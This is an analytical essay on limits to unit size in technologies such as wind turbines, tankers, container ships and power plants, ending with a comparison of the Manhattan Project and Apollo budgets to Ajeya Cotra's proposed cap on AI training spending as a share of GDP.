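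Those savings have to outweigh the extra cost of the turbine. Suppose the turbine makes up 35 per cent of the cost of a 10-megawatt installation, and its cost grows as the rating to the power 1.2. Foundations, cables and installation make up 45 per cent and follow the six-tenths rule, and the remaining 20 per cent grows in proportion to capacity. Going from 10 to 20 megawatts then cuts the cost per megawatt by 6 per cent, but going from 20 to 40 cuts it by only 2 per cent. The cost per megawatt is lowest at about 48 megawatts. If the turbine's exponent were 1.3, it would be lowest at about 22 megawatts, which is smaller than the largest turbine now running.

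The consultancy Roland Berger (2024) concluded that the gains from larger turbines were shrinking and that the race to build them had begun to raise costs. It attributed the higher costs to shorter product lives and uncertainty about future sizes, neither of which the calculation above includes.

### Ratings on land and at sea

The average turbine installed on land in the United States in 2023 had a rating of 3.4 megawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Land-Based Wind Market Report 2024* (2024). That is 4.75 times the average of 1998–99, or growth of about 6.6 per cent a year. The average rotor diameter rose 2.8-fold to 133.8 metres, so the area swept by the rotor rose 7.7-fold, more than the rating did. A turbine with a larger rotor on the same generator reaches full power in weaker winds, so it runs at full power more of the time.

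Roads limit how much larger these machines can become. The US Department of Energy notes that trucks cannot take long blades round tight bends, and that wide tower sections may not fit under bridges. The US national energy laboratory NLR (2025) expects typical American turbines in 2035 to be rated at 3.3 to 8.3 megawatts. The smallest of its designs is rated slightly below the 2023 average, but its blades sweep 22 per cent more area.

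Offshore turbines are much larger. Those installed in 2025 averaged 10.3 megawatts, the first time the average had passed 10, according to the industry body GWEC. The largest in European wind farms at the end of that year were rated at 15 megawatts, according to offshoreWIND.biz (2026). A 26-megawatt turbine from the Chinese company Dongfang Electric holds the record for power. Heise's *26 megawatts* reported that it took the record from a Siemens Gamesa prototype in Denmark.

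| Turbine | Rating | Rotor diameter | Watts per square metre swept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfang | 26 MW | 310 m | 344 | Prototype, on the grid since October 2025 |
| Siemens Gamesa | 21.5 MW | 276 m | 359 | Prototype |
| China Three Gorges and Goldwind | 20 MW | 300 m | 283 | One turbine at sea, on the grid since February 2026 |
| Fanshi wind farm, China | 18 MW | 292 m | 269 | 33 turbines at sea, in full operation since September 2026 |

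Ratings can be misleading here too. The 20-megawatt Chinese turbine would probably generate more in a moderate wind than Siemens Gamesa's 21.5-megawatt prototype, because it sweeps 18 per cent more area.

### Blade weight and the cube law

Canet and colleagues point out in *On the scaling of wind turbine rotors* (2021) that manufacturers cannot simply scale up existing blades, because under the square-cube law a blade enlarged in every dimension gains weight faster than power. Gravity also bends each blade back and forth on every turn, and the resulting stress rises in proportion to the blade's length.

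Actual blades have been lighter than the cube law predicts. PES reports exponents between 2.2 and 2.4. A reader's comment on the Windpower Engineering website quotes two formulas from a 2005 American cost model, with exponents of 2.92 for standard fibreglass blades and 2.53 for advanced ones.

| Weight grows as length to the power | Weight when length doubles | Weight per square metre swept |
|---|---|---|
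| 3 (cube law) | 8.0 times | up 100% |
| 2.92 (standard blades, 2005 model) | 7.5 times | up 89% |
| 2.53 (advanced blades, 2005 model) | 5.8 times | up 44% |
| 2.4 | 5.3 times | up 32% |
| 2.2 | 4.6 times | up 15% |

One reason is that some parts of a blade never had to follow the cube law, such as the skin panels, which grow with the blade's surface area. Better design and materials lowered the exponent further. IEEE Spectrum credits lightweight synthetic materials and balsa wood.

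If blade cost rose in proportion to weight, an exponent of 2.2 to 2.4 would give a cost-capacity exponent of 1.1 to 1.2, close to the 1.23 for modern single-mirror telescopes. But as with telescopes, the historical trend combines the effects of size and better technology. Doubling the length of today's blade without new technology would probably multiply its weight by closer to eight, as the cube law predicts. The engineering study *Upscaling Wind Turbines* concludes that further growth will be cost-efficient only with technological breakthroughs.

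### Replacing models before they have aged

Each larger model needs new moulds, tools and suppliers, and often a larger factory. Installation companies may need ships with taller cranes. Suppose a manufacturer spends 600 million euros developing and tooling up for a new model. That adds 1 million euros to the cost of each turbine if it sells 600, but 3 million if customers switch to something larger after 200. When models are replaced sooner, workers and suppliers also have less time to get better at making each one, so the manufacturer loses some of the savings from repeat production.

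In an article published by Windfair, the Danish manufacturer Vestas called shorter product lives the biggest threat to a viable supply chain and said that introducing larger turbines quickly made it harder to develop reliable ones.

A short interval between models also leaves little time to discover faults, as it did for American makers of steam turbines. If a bearing tends to fail after five years, customers who buy the next model after three years will not yet know about the problem.

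Insurance claims offer some evidence that larger turbines fail sooner. S&P Global reported that GCube, a renewable energy insurer, found that turbines of 8 megawatts or more typically suffered component failures within their first two years, while turbines of 4 to 8 megawatts took an average of five years. However, the larger turbines were newer, and a turbine that has run for only three years cannot yet have failed in its fifth, so some of the difference would appear even if both groups were equally reliable. A fair comparison would measure how often turbines in each group failed in their first two years.

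### Siemens Gamesa's defects

Siemens Gamesa, one of the largest Western manufacturers, lost 4.3 billion euros before special items in the year to September 2023, compared with 0.6 billion the year before. Its parent, Siemens Energy (2024), attributed 2.7 billion of the loss to three charges.

| Charge | Billions of euros | Main cause given |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.5 | Higher expected failure rates, mostly in models that had been running for some time |
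| Third quarter, onshore | 1.6 | Defects in the 4.X and 5.X turbines |
| Third quarter, offshore | 0.6 | Higher product costs and delays in expanding factories |

Most of this was an estimate of future repairs. Each year the company fits a statistical model to recent failures, projects the number of failures over a turbine's life, and multiplies that number by the cost of parts, cranes and ships. Suppose it is responsible for 5,000 turbines and expects to replace a 1-million-euro component in 5 per cent of them. If new data raise the expected rate to 10 per cent, it must immediately record another 250 million euros in costs, even though most of the components are still working. Siemens Energy expected to pay most of the third-quarter onshore charge over the following ten years.

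The 4.X and 5.X are onshore turbines named for their ratings in megawatts. They were larger than the average American turbine of the time but far smaller than the largest offshore turbines. The faults were in certain blades and main bearings, and Siemens Energy said only some turbines of each type had these parts. It stopped selling the 5.X while it corrected the design. It also barred some suppliers from further deliveries and considered claiming damages.

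The losses came when the whole group needed more bank guarantees. Customers for large energy equipment often pay in advance, and a bank promises to compensate them if the manufacturer fails to deliver. In November 2023 Siemens Energy arranged 12 billion euros of guarantees, and the German government agreed to cover 7.5 billion of that if the banks had to pay. According to Siemens Energy's *Excellent performance of conventional businesses in fiscal year 2023*, the government would charge a market fee, and customers rarely call on such guarantees. The guarantees supported orders for gas turbines and grid equipment as well as wind turbines, so the 7.5 billion does not measure what the defects cost the state.

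Siemens Gamesa still lost 1.36 billion euros in the year to September 2025. The following year it made a profit of 8 million euros before special items, according to Infobae's *Siemens Energy logra un resultado récord* (2026). The profit was less than 0.1% of its revenue of 10.6 billion euros, but it met the company's promise to break even in 2026.

### GE Vernova's retreat from 18 megawatts

In late 2022 the American manufacturer GE announced an 18-megawatt offshore turbine. A year later it ruled out anything above 16.5 megawatts because of reliability concerns, according to Energy Connects' *How a Turbine Put The Brakes on NY Offshore Wind Projects*. In February 2024 GE's energy business, which became the separate company GE Vernova that year, told investors it would concentrate on a 15.5-megawatt "workhorse". Its chief executive called the decision essential to repairing the company's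 balance sheet, as Good (2024) reported.

In April 2024 New York cancelled its provisional awards to three planned wind farms that had depended on the larger turbine. ESG Dive gives their capacities as 1,404, 1,314 and 1,314 megawatts, all exact multiples of 18. Together they would have needed 224 turbines of 18 megawatts or 261 of 15.5 megawatts, 17 per cent more. ENR reported that the cost of redesigning the projects for more turbines undermined their economics. This is good evidence that larger turbines still saved developers money, at least once they had planned around them.

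Blade length probably had little to do with GE Vernova's decision to cancel the larger turbine. Storrow and Richards (2024), in *How the death of a mega-turbine rattled US offshore wind*, wrote that the cancelled machine had longer blades, but Energy Connects gives both models 250-metre rotors, which fits the smaller model's full name, Haliade-X 15.5 MW-250. If the rotors were the same size, the company gave up a more powerful generator and kept the large rotor. The 261 smaller turbines would then have swept 17 per cent more area than the 224 larger ones, so some of the extra cost would have bought extra electricity.

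The company's best-known blade failure came later, in July 2024, when a blade broke on one of its turbines at the Vineyard Wind project and debris washed up on the beaches of Nantucket, Massachusetts. GE Vernova blamed poor bonding at a Canadian factory, said its inspectors should have caught the problem, and said it had found no sign of a design flaw. This explanation would apply to a badly made blade of any length, though a new, very long blade may be harder to make well.

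### Vestas's case for a pause

Vestas announced a 15-megawatt turbine in 2021, then the largest in the world. In January 2023 its chief executive, Henrik Andersen, said the company had no plans to build a larger one, according to Bloomberg's *Wind Turbines Are Big Enough for Now, Vestas CEO Says*. He thought the industry's main task for the next decade was to produce more turbines. In an interview with the business school IMD, he complained of an "arms race" in which manufacturers had spent "silly money".

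Van Beers and Vedel, in *Offshore wind ambitions can be met more efficiently*, made the same case on behalf of Vestas and Sif, a Dutch company that makes foundations. Both companies would benefit from a pause, because Vestas could sell its 15-megawatt model for longer and Sif would not have to re-equip its factory as soon. Their interest is a reason to want independent cost data, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

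A manufacturer that stops building larger turbines while its competitors continue risks losing orders to them. Roland Berger attributed this race partly to governments, some of which award projects through competitive auctions to reduce costs. A developer can offer a lower price by assuming that a larger turbine will be ready when construction starts. The New York developers had planned their projects around a machine that GE had announced but not yet built.

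### Size, inflation and fixed prices

Turbine makers' costs rose sharply after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to turbine size. Energy Connects' *Vestas CEO Says $217 Billion Wind Industry Has Yet to Reach ‘Maturity’* attributed Vestas's loss of more than $1 billion in 2022 to soaring costs and disrupted supply chains. Andersen, the company's chief executive, responded by raising prices.

Contracts made the losses worse because manufacturers often agree a price years before they deliver. If a turbine sells for 100 and should cost 95 to make, a 15 per cent rise in costs turns a profit of 5 into a loss of about 9. Siemens Energy reported that Siemens Gamesa was still paying high prices for parts for projects it had already committed to, and that some of its binding offers would lose money if customers accepted them. It has since tried to include clauses that raise the price when costs rise.

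Developers had similar problems. Roland Berger estimated that price increases and supply bottlenecks had raised offshore wind costs by 40 per cent since 2022. By comparison, the 17 per cent increase in turbine positions in New York would have added about 7 per cent to the project's cost, if the work at each position makes up 40 per cent of the total. Interest rates matter about as much as inflation, because a wind farm has no fuel bill and owners pay nearly all its cost at the start. Raising the rate from 4 to 7 per cent increases the yearly payment on a 25-year loan by 34 per cent, whatever the size of the turbines.

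Siemens Energy's accounts allow only a rough separation of these causes. About 2.1 billion euros of Siemens Gamesa's 4.3-billion loss in 2023 came from the two charges for failures. Another 0.6 billion came from the offshore business, where the company was opening factories and converting others to larger turbines. The remaining 1.6 billion came from other causes, including unprofitable orders.

Not all of the 2.7 billion can be attributed to size. Some of the failures were in older models, and poor parts from suppliers could have caused others. The factory delays came partly from late building work and a shortage of workers, and the company was expanding to make more turbines as well as larger ones. The accounting categories don't separate the losses by cause. The largest, at 1.2 billion euros, is for *onerous contracts*, orders that will cost more to fulfil than the customer will pay. Expensive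 steel, a faulty bearing and a slow factory can all make a contract onerous.

Failure rates for large and small turbines of the same age would be much better evidence. Economists had something close to this for steam turbines because utilities reported how each unit performed. Siemens Gamesa must have similar data to make its forecasts, but its annual report gives only the financial effect. It is plausible that rapid model changes contributed to the defects, but the company's accounts cannot show how much.

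### Chinese turbines of 18 megawatts and more

The Maritime Executive (2025) reported that Western companies had generally stopped work on turbines above 18 megawatts, leaving these machines to Chinese companies. Siemens Gamesa is an exception and has built a 21.5-megawatt prototype. Selling it would mean taking on the costs of another new model just as the company has stopped losing money.

Dongfang's record 26-megawatt turbine is also a prototype. The company designed it for use at sea, but it stands at a test centre on land, according to Yang (2025), in *China tests world's largest single-capacity offshore wind turbine*. OKDIARIO's *China switched on a 26 MW wind turbine* gives its expected output as 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 44 per cent of what it would generate at constant full power.

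The 20-megawatt turbine from China Three Gorges and Goldwind stands more than 30 kilometres off Fujian, in water over 40 metres deep. Xinhua's *World's first 20 MW offshore wind turbine powers grid in China* reported its connection to the grid. Its builders say the whole turbine weighs less than 40 tonnes per megawatt, over 20 per cent below the industry average, which would be a considerable achievement for a machine with such a large rotor for its rating. But Offshore Engineer's *China Installs ‘World’s First’ 20MW Offshore Wind Turbine* reports that it is part of a national research programme and will serve as a test platform for later models. A sponsor may accept costs on a research project that a commercial buyer would not.

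The Fanshi wind farm in Guangdong is stronger evidence of commercial demand. Its owner, China General Nuclear Power, installed 131 turbines, 33 of them rated at 18 megawatts, and the project entered full operation on 24 September 2026, according to *China's new offshore wind power project using ultra-large wind turbines* (Chu, 2026). The 18-megawatt turbines have a higher rating than any in European wind farms at the end of 2025, and their rotors are 42 metres wider than those GE Vernova planned.

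Offshore wind power in China costs less than half as much as in Britain, according to Engineers Ireland. Size can explain only a small part of that gap, since most Chinese turbines are much smaller than the new ones, and Chinese manufacturers may also benefit from cheaper labour, materials and finance. A better test of the effect of size would be to compare the costs of the 18-megawatt turbines at Fanshi and the other 98 there, which stand in the same sea and share an owner and supply chain.

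Their reliability will take longer to establish. If faults take as long to appear at Fanshi as they did in GCube's 4 to 8 megawatt turbines, many will not show up until about 2031.

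## Comparisons across many technologies, including those that kept growing

People write about supertankers and the A380 partly because their growth ended, so a collection of such cases makes endings look more common than they are. Studies that follow many technologies at once reduce this bias but don't remove it. The most useful are by Charlie Wilson, who began them at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. Wilson gathered data on eleven technologies for *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies* (2009) and kept eight: oil refineries, coal, gas, nuclear and wind power, passenger jets, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs. *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) added hydroelectric power. To compare the technologies, he expressed every capacity in megawatts, estimating the power of aircraft by multiplying engine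 thrust by cruising speed.

### Separate curves for units and industries

Wilson described growth with a *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially, slows and then levels off:

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, t0 is the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the steepness. Rising from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b. He fitted one set of curves to the largest and average sizes of new units, and another to the industry's cumulative capacity, which counts every unit ever built, including those since scrapped.

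| | Fitted result for unit size | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Largest units rose from 10 to 90% of their ceiling in 11 years, average units in 18 | 50 MW in 1956 to 1,300 MW about 20 years later |
| Passenger jets | Largest in 19 years, average in 38 | Engine power from 70 MW in 1958 to about 300 MW in 2007 |
| Coal units, mostly rich countries | Ceiling of about 1,000 MW for the largest units | 300 MW in 1955 to 1,300 MW in 1973 |
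| Wind turbines, Denmark | Ceiling of 1.8 MW for the average unit | Largest Vestas model from 0.7 MW in 1997 to 3 MW in 2002 |

The gap between the largest and the average units depends on how varied the customers are. Each nuclear reactor needs its own permits, operating staff and waste arrangements, so nearly every buyer wanted a large one, whereas gas turbines serve everything from a single building to a national grid. The largest gas turbines took 41 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling, and the average ones took 64.

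### Many small units before large ones

In most of these industries, companies built small units for decades before sizes rose quickly. Wilson called this period of experiment the *formative phase*, and measured it from the first commercial unit until new units reached a tenth of the eventual maximum size. It took about 40 years and 3,500 units for hydroelectric turbines, about 50 years and at least 775 units for coal, and only ten years and 25 reactors for nuclear power. Denmark had installed more than 1,400 wind turbines by the time its formative phase ended in 1987.

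The figure for coal is doubtful. Wilson ended its formative phase in 1950, but he also reported a 300-megawatt unit in 1930, which was already 23 per cent of the later maximum. He presumably took the date from the fitted curve rather than the units. By his own definition, the phase lasted less than 30 years.

Wilson concluded that early jumps in size are risky. Nuclear units grew fivefold in the decade after 1956, and he linked this haste to the complexity that later made large reactors more expensive. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands tried to build large wind turbines early and failed to establish lasting industries, while Denmark succeeded with small ones. Wilson's conclusion is sensible and agrees with the American experience of steam turbines designed by extrapolation, but it rests on a few cases that differed in other ways, such as subsidies and home markets. Nuclear power also suffered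 from accidents, tighter regulation and slower growth in electricity demand, any of which could have hurt it even without the rush to large units.

An industry can keep growing long after its units stop getting bigger. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that an industry's peak growth can lag the rise in unit size by up to 20 years. Most of the increase in jet size came in little more than a decade, between the Boeing 707 and the 747, but the number of aircraft kept growing for half a century.

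In *Scaling Dynamics in Energy Technologies*, a presentation at Harvard, Wilson (2009) attributed the start and continuation of industry growth to more units, not larger ones. By his figures, the nuclear industry had built about 525 units by 2000, with a total capacity of 400,000 megawatts. The average unit was about 760 megawatts, 15 times the size of the first. Measured in logarithms, the increase in the number of units therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in capacity, though counting from a single unit raises that share. Increases in unit size can also contribute more than added units for a while. The average new coal unit in rich countries quadrupled in size between 1955 and 1973, after which the industry went back to growing mainly by adding units.

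### The 22-year average

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, estimated that the formative phase lasted 22 years on average across 16 technologies. They counted from the first commercial product that led to continuing production until 2.5 per cent of potential users had adopted the technology. The phase ranged from 4 years for a type of oil-refining equipment to 85 for stationary steam engines. Leaving out steam engines reduces the average to 18 years. Taking the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology raises the average to 75 years.

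Customers can adopt a technology while its units are still small, so the 22 years is not the usual wait before machines can become large. Coal power, for example, has a formative phase of 9 years by this definition and 50 by Wilson's earlier one. Bento and Wilson also found that unit size did not explain how long the phase lasted. Technologies that could use existing infrastructure, as wind turbines used the electricity grid, tended to have shorter phases. Recent technologies showed no clear sign of having shorter phases than old ones.

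### Learning curves that include the effect of size

Wilson shared Healey's concern that learning rates, the percentage fall in cost each time total output doubles, include savings from larger units. Counting those savings as learning can cause a large error.

Suppose an industry's cumulative capacity rises 16-fold, or four doublings, while its cost per megawatt falls by 40 per cent. The apparent learning rate is 12 per cent per doubling. But suppose the average unit also became four times as large. If costs follow Fisher's cost-capacity exponent of 0.84 for American power stations, size alone would have cut the cost per megawatt by 20 per cent, leaving a learning rate of 7 per cent. At an exponent of 0.6, size would have cut it by 43 per cent, more than the whole observed fall.

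This matters most when units stop growing, because a forecaster who projects the 12 per cent rate forward would be counting on savings that are no longer available. The forecaster may then blame the higher-than-expected costs on a lack of innovation.

### Container ships and nuclear turbines

Container ships kept growing for decades after tankers stopped. Shipping lines measure them by how many standard 20-foot containers they can carry.

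| Year | Ship | Capacity, 20-foot containers | Average growth a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | President Truman | 4,300 | |
| 2006 | Emma Maersk | about 15,000 | 7% |
| 2013 | Maersk Mc-Kinney Møller | 18,300 | 3% |
| 2020 | HMM Algeciras | 24,000 | 4% |
| 2023 | MSC Irina | 24,300 | 0.5% |

The width of the Panama Canal's old locks seemed to limit ships to somewhat under 5,000 containers, until shipping lines began ordering ships for routes that did not use the canal. In 1999 naval architects at Delft, in the Netherlands, proposed a ship for 18,000 containers as the ultimate size, because a larger one would be too deep for the Strait of Malacca. Owners had a ship of that capacity 14 years later, and it needed several metres less water than the Delft design. Later ships carried another third more containers, partly because they were stacked higher, in hulls that were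 still about 400 metres long and only slightly wider.

Cargo probably explains much of the difference from tankers. The operator of a very large tanker has to find two standard consignments of oil at once, whereas a container ship combines boxes from thousands of customers. Shipping lines also formed alliances to share space on each other's ships, which made large ships easier to fill. The largest container ships can pass through the Suez Canal fully loaded, and ports have deepened their channels and bought taller cranes to handle them. Growth nearly stopped between 2020 and 2023, but three years is too short to show that container ships have reached their maximum size, given how long the 747 held its record before the A380.

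Nuclear turbine-generators also outgrew those in coal stations. Two units at Taishan in southern China, which entered service in 2018 and 2019, each generate about 1,750 megawatts before the plant's own use. Reactors supply cooler steam at lower pressure than modern coal boilers, so their turbines avoid the conditions that damaged the most advanced coal units. Many also spin at half the speed, which reduces the force on each blade, so the blades can be longer. Owners also had a strong reason to get more power from each reactor, because so much of the cost and effort of a nuclear station comes with each one.

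But their growth has been slow. The French station at Chooz had units of about 1,560 megawatts in 1996, so the record rose by only 12 per cent in the next 22 years. The units under construction at Hinkley Point in Britain are barely larger than Taishan's, and China has since built many reactors of around 1,200 megawatts. Wilson dates a 1,500-megawatt unit at Ignalina in Lithuania to 1984, but that reactor drove two 750-megawatt turbines.

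### How well the evidence supports a general rule

Wilson's curves all level off partly because he accepted an industry's curve only if the data had reached at least 60 per cent of the fitted ceiling. This rule excluded solar panels, mobile phones, and wind power everywhere except Denmark, which were all still growing too fast. He acknowledged that the rule favoured mature and successful technologies, and argued that the excluded ones were probably at an earlier stage of the same S-shaped pattern. They may well have been, since nothing can grow exponentially for ever, but that is an assumption of the method and cannot count as evidence for it.

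The fitting also left Wilson a good deal of choice. For some technologies, he selected the record-setting units that gave the best fit. For gas power and refineries, he ended the data where the curve fitted best, around the time of the oil shocks, but gas power later started growing again. The 60 per cent rule could not have caught this, because it compares the data with the fitted ceiling, and a temporary pause makes that ceiling look close.

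A ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. Suppose two machines start at size 1 and initially grow by about 22 per cent a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. If both follow logistic curves, their sizes after ten years are 6.9 and 7.3. Measurement errors of a few per cent would hide the tenfold difference between their ceilings. Wilson cited simulations in which data covering the first 60 per cent of the curve, with 5 per cent errors, gave the ceiling to within about 8 per cent. The uncertainty grew rapidly when the data stopped before the halfway point.

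Those simulations assume that growth is logistic, but coal power units did not grow that way. The largest unit in rich countries stayed at 300 megawatts from 1930 to 1955, so an analyst in 1954 would have had about 25 years of evidence for a ceiling. Soon afterward, sizes rose more than fourfold.

Several of Wilson's own ceilings have since proved too low:

- His curve for the average Danish wind turbine levelled off at 1.8 megawatts. The average turbine installed on land in the United States in 2023 was nearly twice that size, and offshore turbines worldwide averaged 10.3 megawatts in 2025.
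- His ceiling for the largest coal units in Asia was about 800 megawatts. The Pingshan unit in China is 69 per cent larger.
- The highest ceiling he fitted for any coal, gas or nuclear unit was 1,493 megawatts, and Taishan's turbine-generators exceed it by 17 per cent.

Wilson stressed that the curves only described past data and were not forecasts. He separately expected wind turbines to reach at least 10 megawatts, which was a much better guide than the curve. Engineers and executives have also had a mixed record of predicting size, including the premature warning about turbine sizes in 1955 and the 1974 forecast of a tanker of nearly a million tonnes.

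A fairer test would choose technologies while they are growing and then follow all of them. The table roughly does this for eight kinds of machine, starting in the mid-1970s.

| Largest unit | Mid-1970s | Largest since | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tanker | 554,000 tonnes | 565,000 tonnes | 1.02 |
| Coal generating unit | 1,300 MW | 1,350 MW | 1.04 |
| Nuclear turbine-generator | 1,300 MW | 1,750 MW | 1.3 |
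| Airliner, typical seats | about 370 | 525 | 1.4 |
| Optical telescope, aperture | 6 m | about 10 m | 1.7 |
| Container ship, 20-foot containers | about 3,000 | 24,300 | 8 |
| Wind turbine | 1.25 MW, an American machine of 1941 | 26 MW | 21 |
| Particle collider, collision energy | 62 GeV | 13,600 GeV | about 220 |

Five of the eight technologies less than doubled in unit size in half a century, while the other three grew at least eightfold. The Extremely Large Telescope would raise the factor for telescopes to 6.5 if it opens as planned. The list is not a random sample, because container ships and wind turbines are included partly because they kept growing. Doubling aperture is also a bigger step than doubling megawatts. Even so, the list supports neither a rule that unit size soon stops growing nor a rule that it usually keeps growing. Recent growth rates would not have shown which technologies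 would keep growing. The record tanker size had been rising by more than 10 per cent a year until 1973, faster than container ships grew over any of the periods in the table above.

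## National accounts: how much of a country's income the largest projects have taken

Spending on a single machine cannot grow faster than the economy for ever, so gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is an obvious basis for estimating an upper limit. At least one influential AI forecast has based such a limit on the most expensive American projects of the twentieth century, but percentages that look comparable often measure different things.

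### Three programmes and four measures

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compared the project that built the first atomic bombs, the programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, and federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Energy research, 1974–2008 |
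|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2008 dollars | 22 billion | 98 billion | 118 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | 4 billion | 7 billion | 3 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost the most in total but the least per year. Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, yet both took the same share of GDP in their peak years because the economy was much smaller in the 1940s.

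A project's share of federal spending also depends on the size of the government. If the Manhattan Project at its peak took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, the government was then spending about 40 per cent of GDP. That fits the war years better than fiscal 1946, which the Congressional Research Service gives as the project's peak year. Employment on the project had already peaked in 1944, at 125,310 people, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013).

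The 0.8 per cent of GDP that some writers give for the Moon programme covers all of NASA, the American space agency. It agrees with CBS News' *Apollo 11*, which put NASA at 4.4 per cent of the federal budget in 1966, twice Apollo's share in the table. The Congressional Research Service lists 4.5 billion dollars for NASA that year, of which 3 billion went to Apollo. That total is only 0.6 per cent of GDP, perhaps because it leaves out some staff and buildings.

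### Apollo's cost in dollars and as a share of the economy

Analysts can update an old cost by multiplying each year's spending by the rise in prices since then, which estimates what the same work would cost now. They can also multiply it by the growth of GDP in current dollars, which gives the sum that would take the same share of today's economy. The space policy analyst Casey Dreier used both methods in *A new accounting for Apollo*.

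| Apollo's cost | Billions of dollars | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's total, prices of the time | 19.4 | Congressional Research Service |
| With facilities, salaries and overhead, prices of the time | 25.8 | Dreier |
| NASA's total, 2008 prices | 97.9 | Congressional Research Service |
| Dreier's total, 2019 prices | 263.8 | Dreier |
| Dreier's total, same share of GDP in 2019 | 641.4 | Dreier |

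Apollo cost 264 billion dollars by one method and 641 billion by the other. Adding the robotic Moon probes and Project Gemini, which prepared astronauts for Apollo, raises the higher figure to 702 billion. The choice of price index also affects the estimate. Dreier used an index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster than prices in general.

The gap is wider for the Manhattan Project because the economy has had longer to grow since then. The project cost 2.2 billion dollars when US GDP was a little over 200 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of a year's GDP. The same share today would be about 300 billion dollars. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* instead compared the project's inflation-adjusted cost of 36 billion dollars with the 1.6 trillion that investors have reportedly put into AI since 2013. By that measure AI has cost 44 times as much,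 but the ratio falls to about 5 if the Manhattan Project is measured by its share of the economy. Even then, this compares one project with more than a decade of investment in an entire industry.

### Single projects and whole industries

The Manhattan Project was a collection of installations. Its managers did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they built plants for several. The largest, the K-25 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, cost 512 million dollars, or 27 per cent of the project's spending to the end of 1945, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Its cost equalled about a quarter of 1 per cent of one year's GDP, spread over its construction.

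*Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by Tunguz, compares the peak years of the railway and telecommunications booms with those of Apollo and the Manhattan Project, all as shares of GDP. But many separate companies built the railways and the telephone and data networks, and each raised its own money. If twenty companies each spend 0.1 per cent of GDP, their industry spends 2 per cent. An industry's share can therefore show how much private investment a field attracted, but not how large its largest project was. The railway percentages are also less certain than the others, because official US GDP figures begin in 1929 and economic historians have had to reconstruct earlier ones.

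In public spending, too, the largest projects took a much smaller share of GDP than their fields as a whole. Federal research and development reached nearly 2 per cent of GDP in 1964, according to the economists Gruber and Johnson, quoted in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*. Apollo's 0.4 per cent in 1966 was about a fifth of that. National defence took more than 40 per cent of GDP in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), about a hundred times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts US spending on tanks alone at 64 billion dollars in 1996 prices. That was about three times the cost of the bomb, so the United States could have afforded a much larger bomb project.

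### Cotra's cap of 1 per cent

The best-known attempt to set a ceiling for AI spending is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when developers could afford enough computing to train *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost 1 billion dollars in 2025, and that this figure would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. After that, it would grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3 per cent a year. On these assumptions, spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

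Rose Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In 2019 several large technology companies held between 50 and more than 100 billion dollars in cash, and were typically worth about ten times their cash. Cotra thought that such a company could borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value for a project as promising as transformative AI, which would raise another 100 to 500 billion. By about 2040, it could spend hundreds of billions on one project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about 100 billion for the run. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two. The version of Cotra's model that Hadshar compared with other forecasts used 2.5 years.

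Cotra based the cap on past projects. She put the Manhattan Project at about 1.7 per cent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo at 3.6 per cent, spread over its four peak years. The Apollo figure cannot be right as described, because at 0.4 per cent a year Apollo could have taken at most 1.6 per cent in four years, and even the whole of NASA only 3.2 per cent. Her figure is close to the cost of the entire lunar effort, 28 billion dollars in Dreier's accounts, divided by 1966 GDP. The Manhattan figure also looks high, since the project's total was nearer 1 per cent.

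Correcting these numbers does not rule out Cotra's cap. In total, the Manhattan Project took about 1 per cent of a year's GDP and Apollo about 3.5 per cent, so a run costing 1 per cent would be about as large as the Manhattan Project. But the cap applies only to the final run. By Cotra's ratio, the whole project could then cost 2 to 10 per cent of a year's GDP, and the upper end is well above Apollo's share.

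Buying the computers would cost more than the run itself, because Cotra priced computing at rental rates and a run uses only part of a chip's working life. If the rent just covers the price of the chips over four years, a 100-day run costing 1 per cent of GDP needs a cluster worth nearly 15 per cent of GDP. A year-long run at the same cost would need one worth 4 per cent. The owner could use the cluster for other work before and after the run, but someone would have to pay for it up front.

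Critics have argued both that the cap is too high and that it is too low. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* questioned the use of Manhattan and Apollo as guides to spending in 2100. It also argued that Cotra's assumption of a clear incentive to build TAI gave an upper bound instead of a middle estimate. But the cap could be too low, because a company that sells worldwide need not be limited by one country's income. World output is about four times that of the United States, so a cap of 1 per cent of world output would allow two more doublings of spending, or four more years of growth at Cotra's pace.

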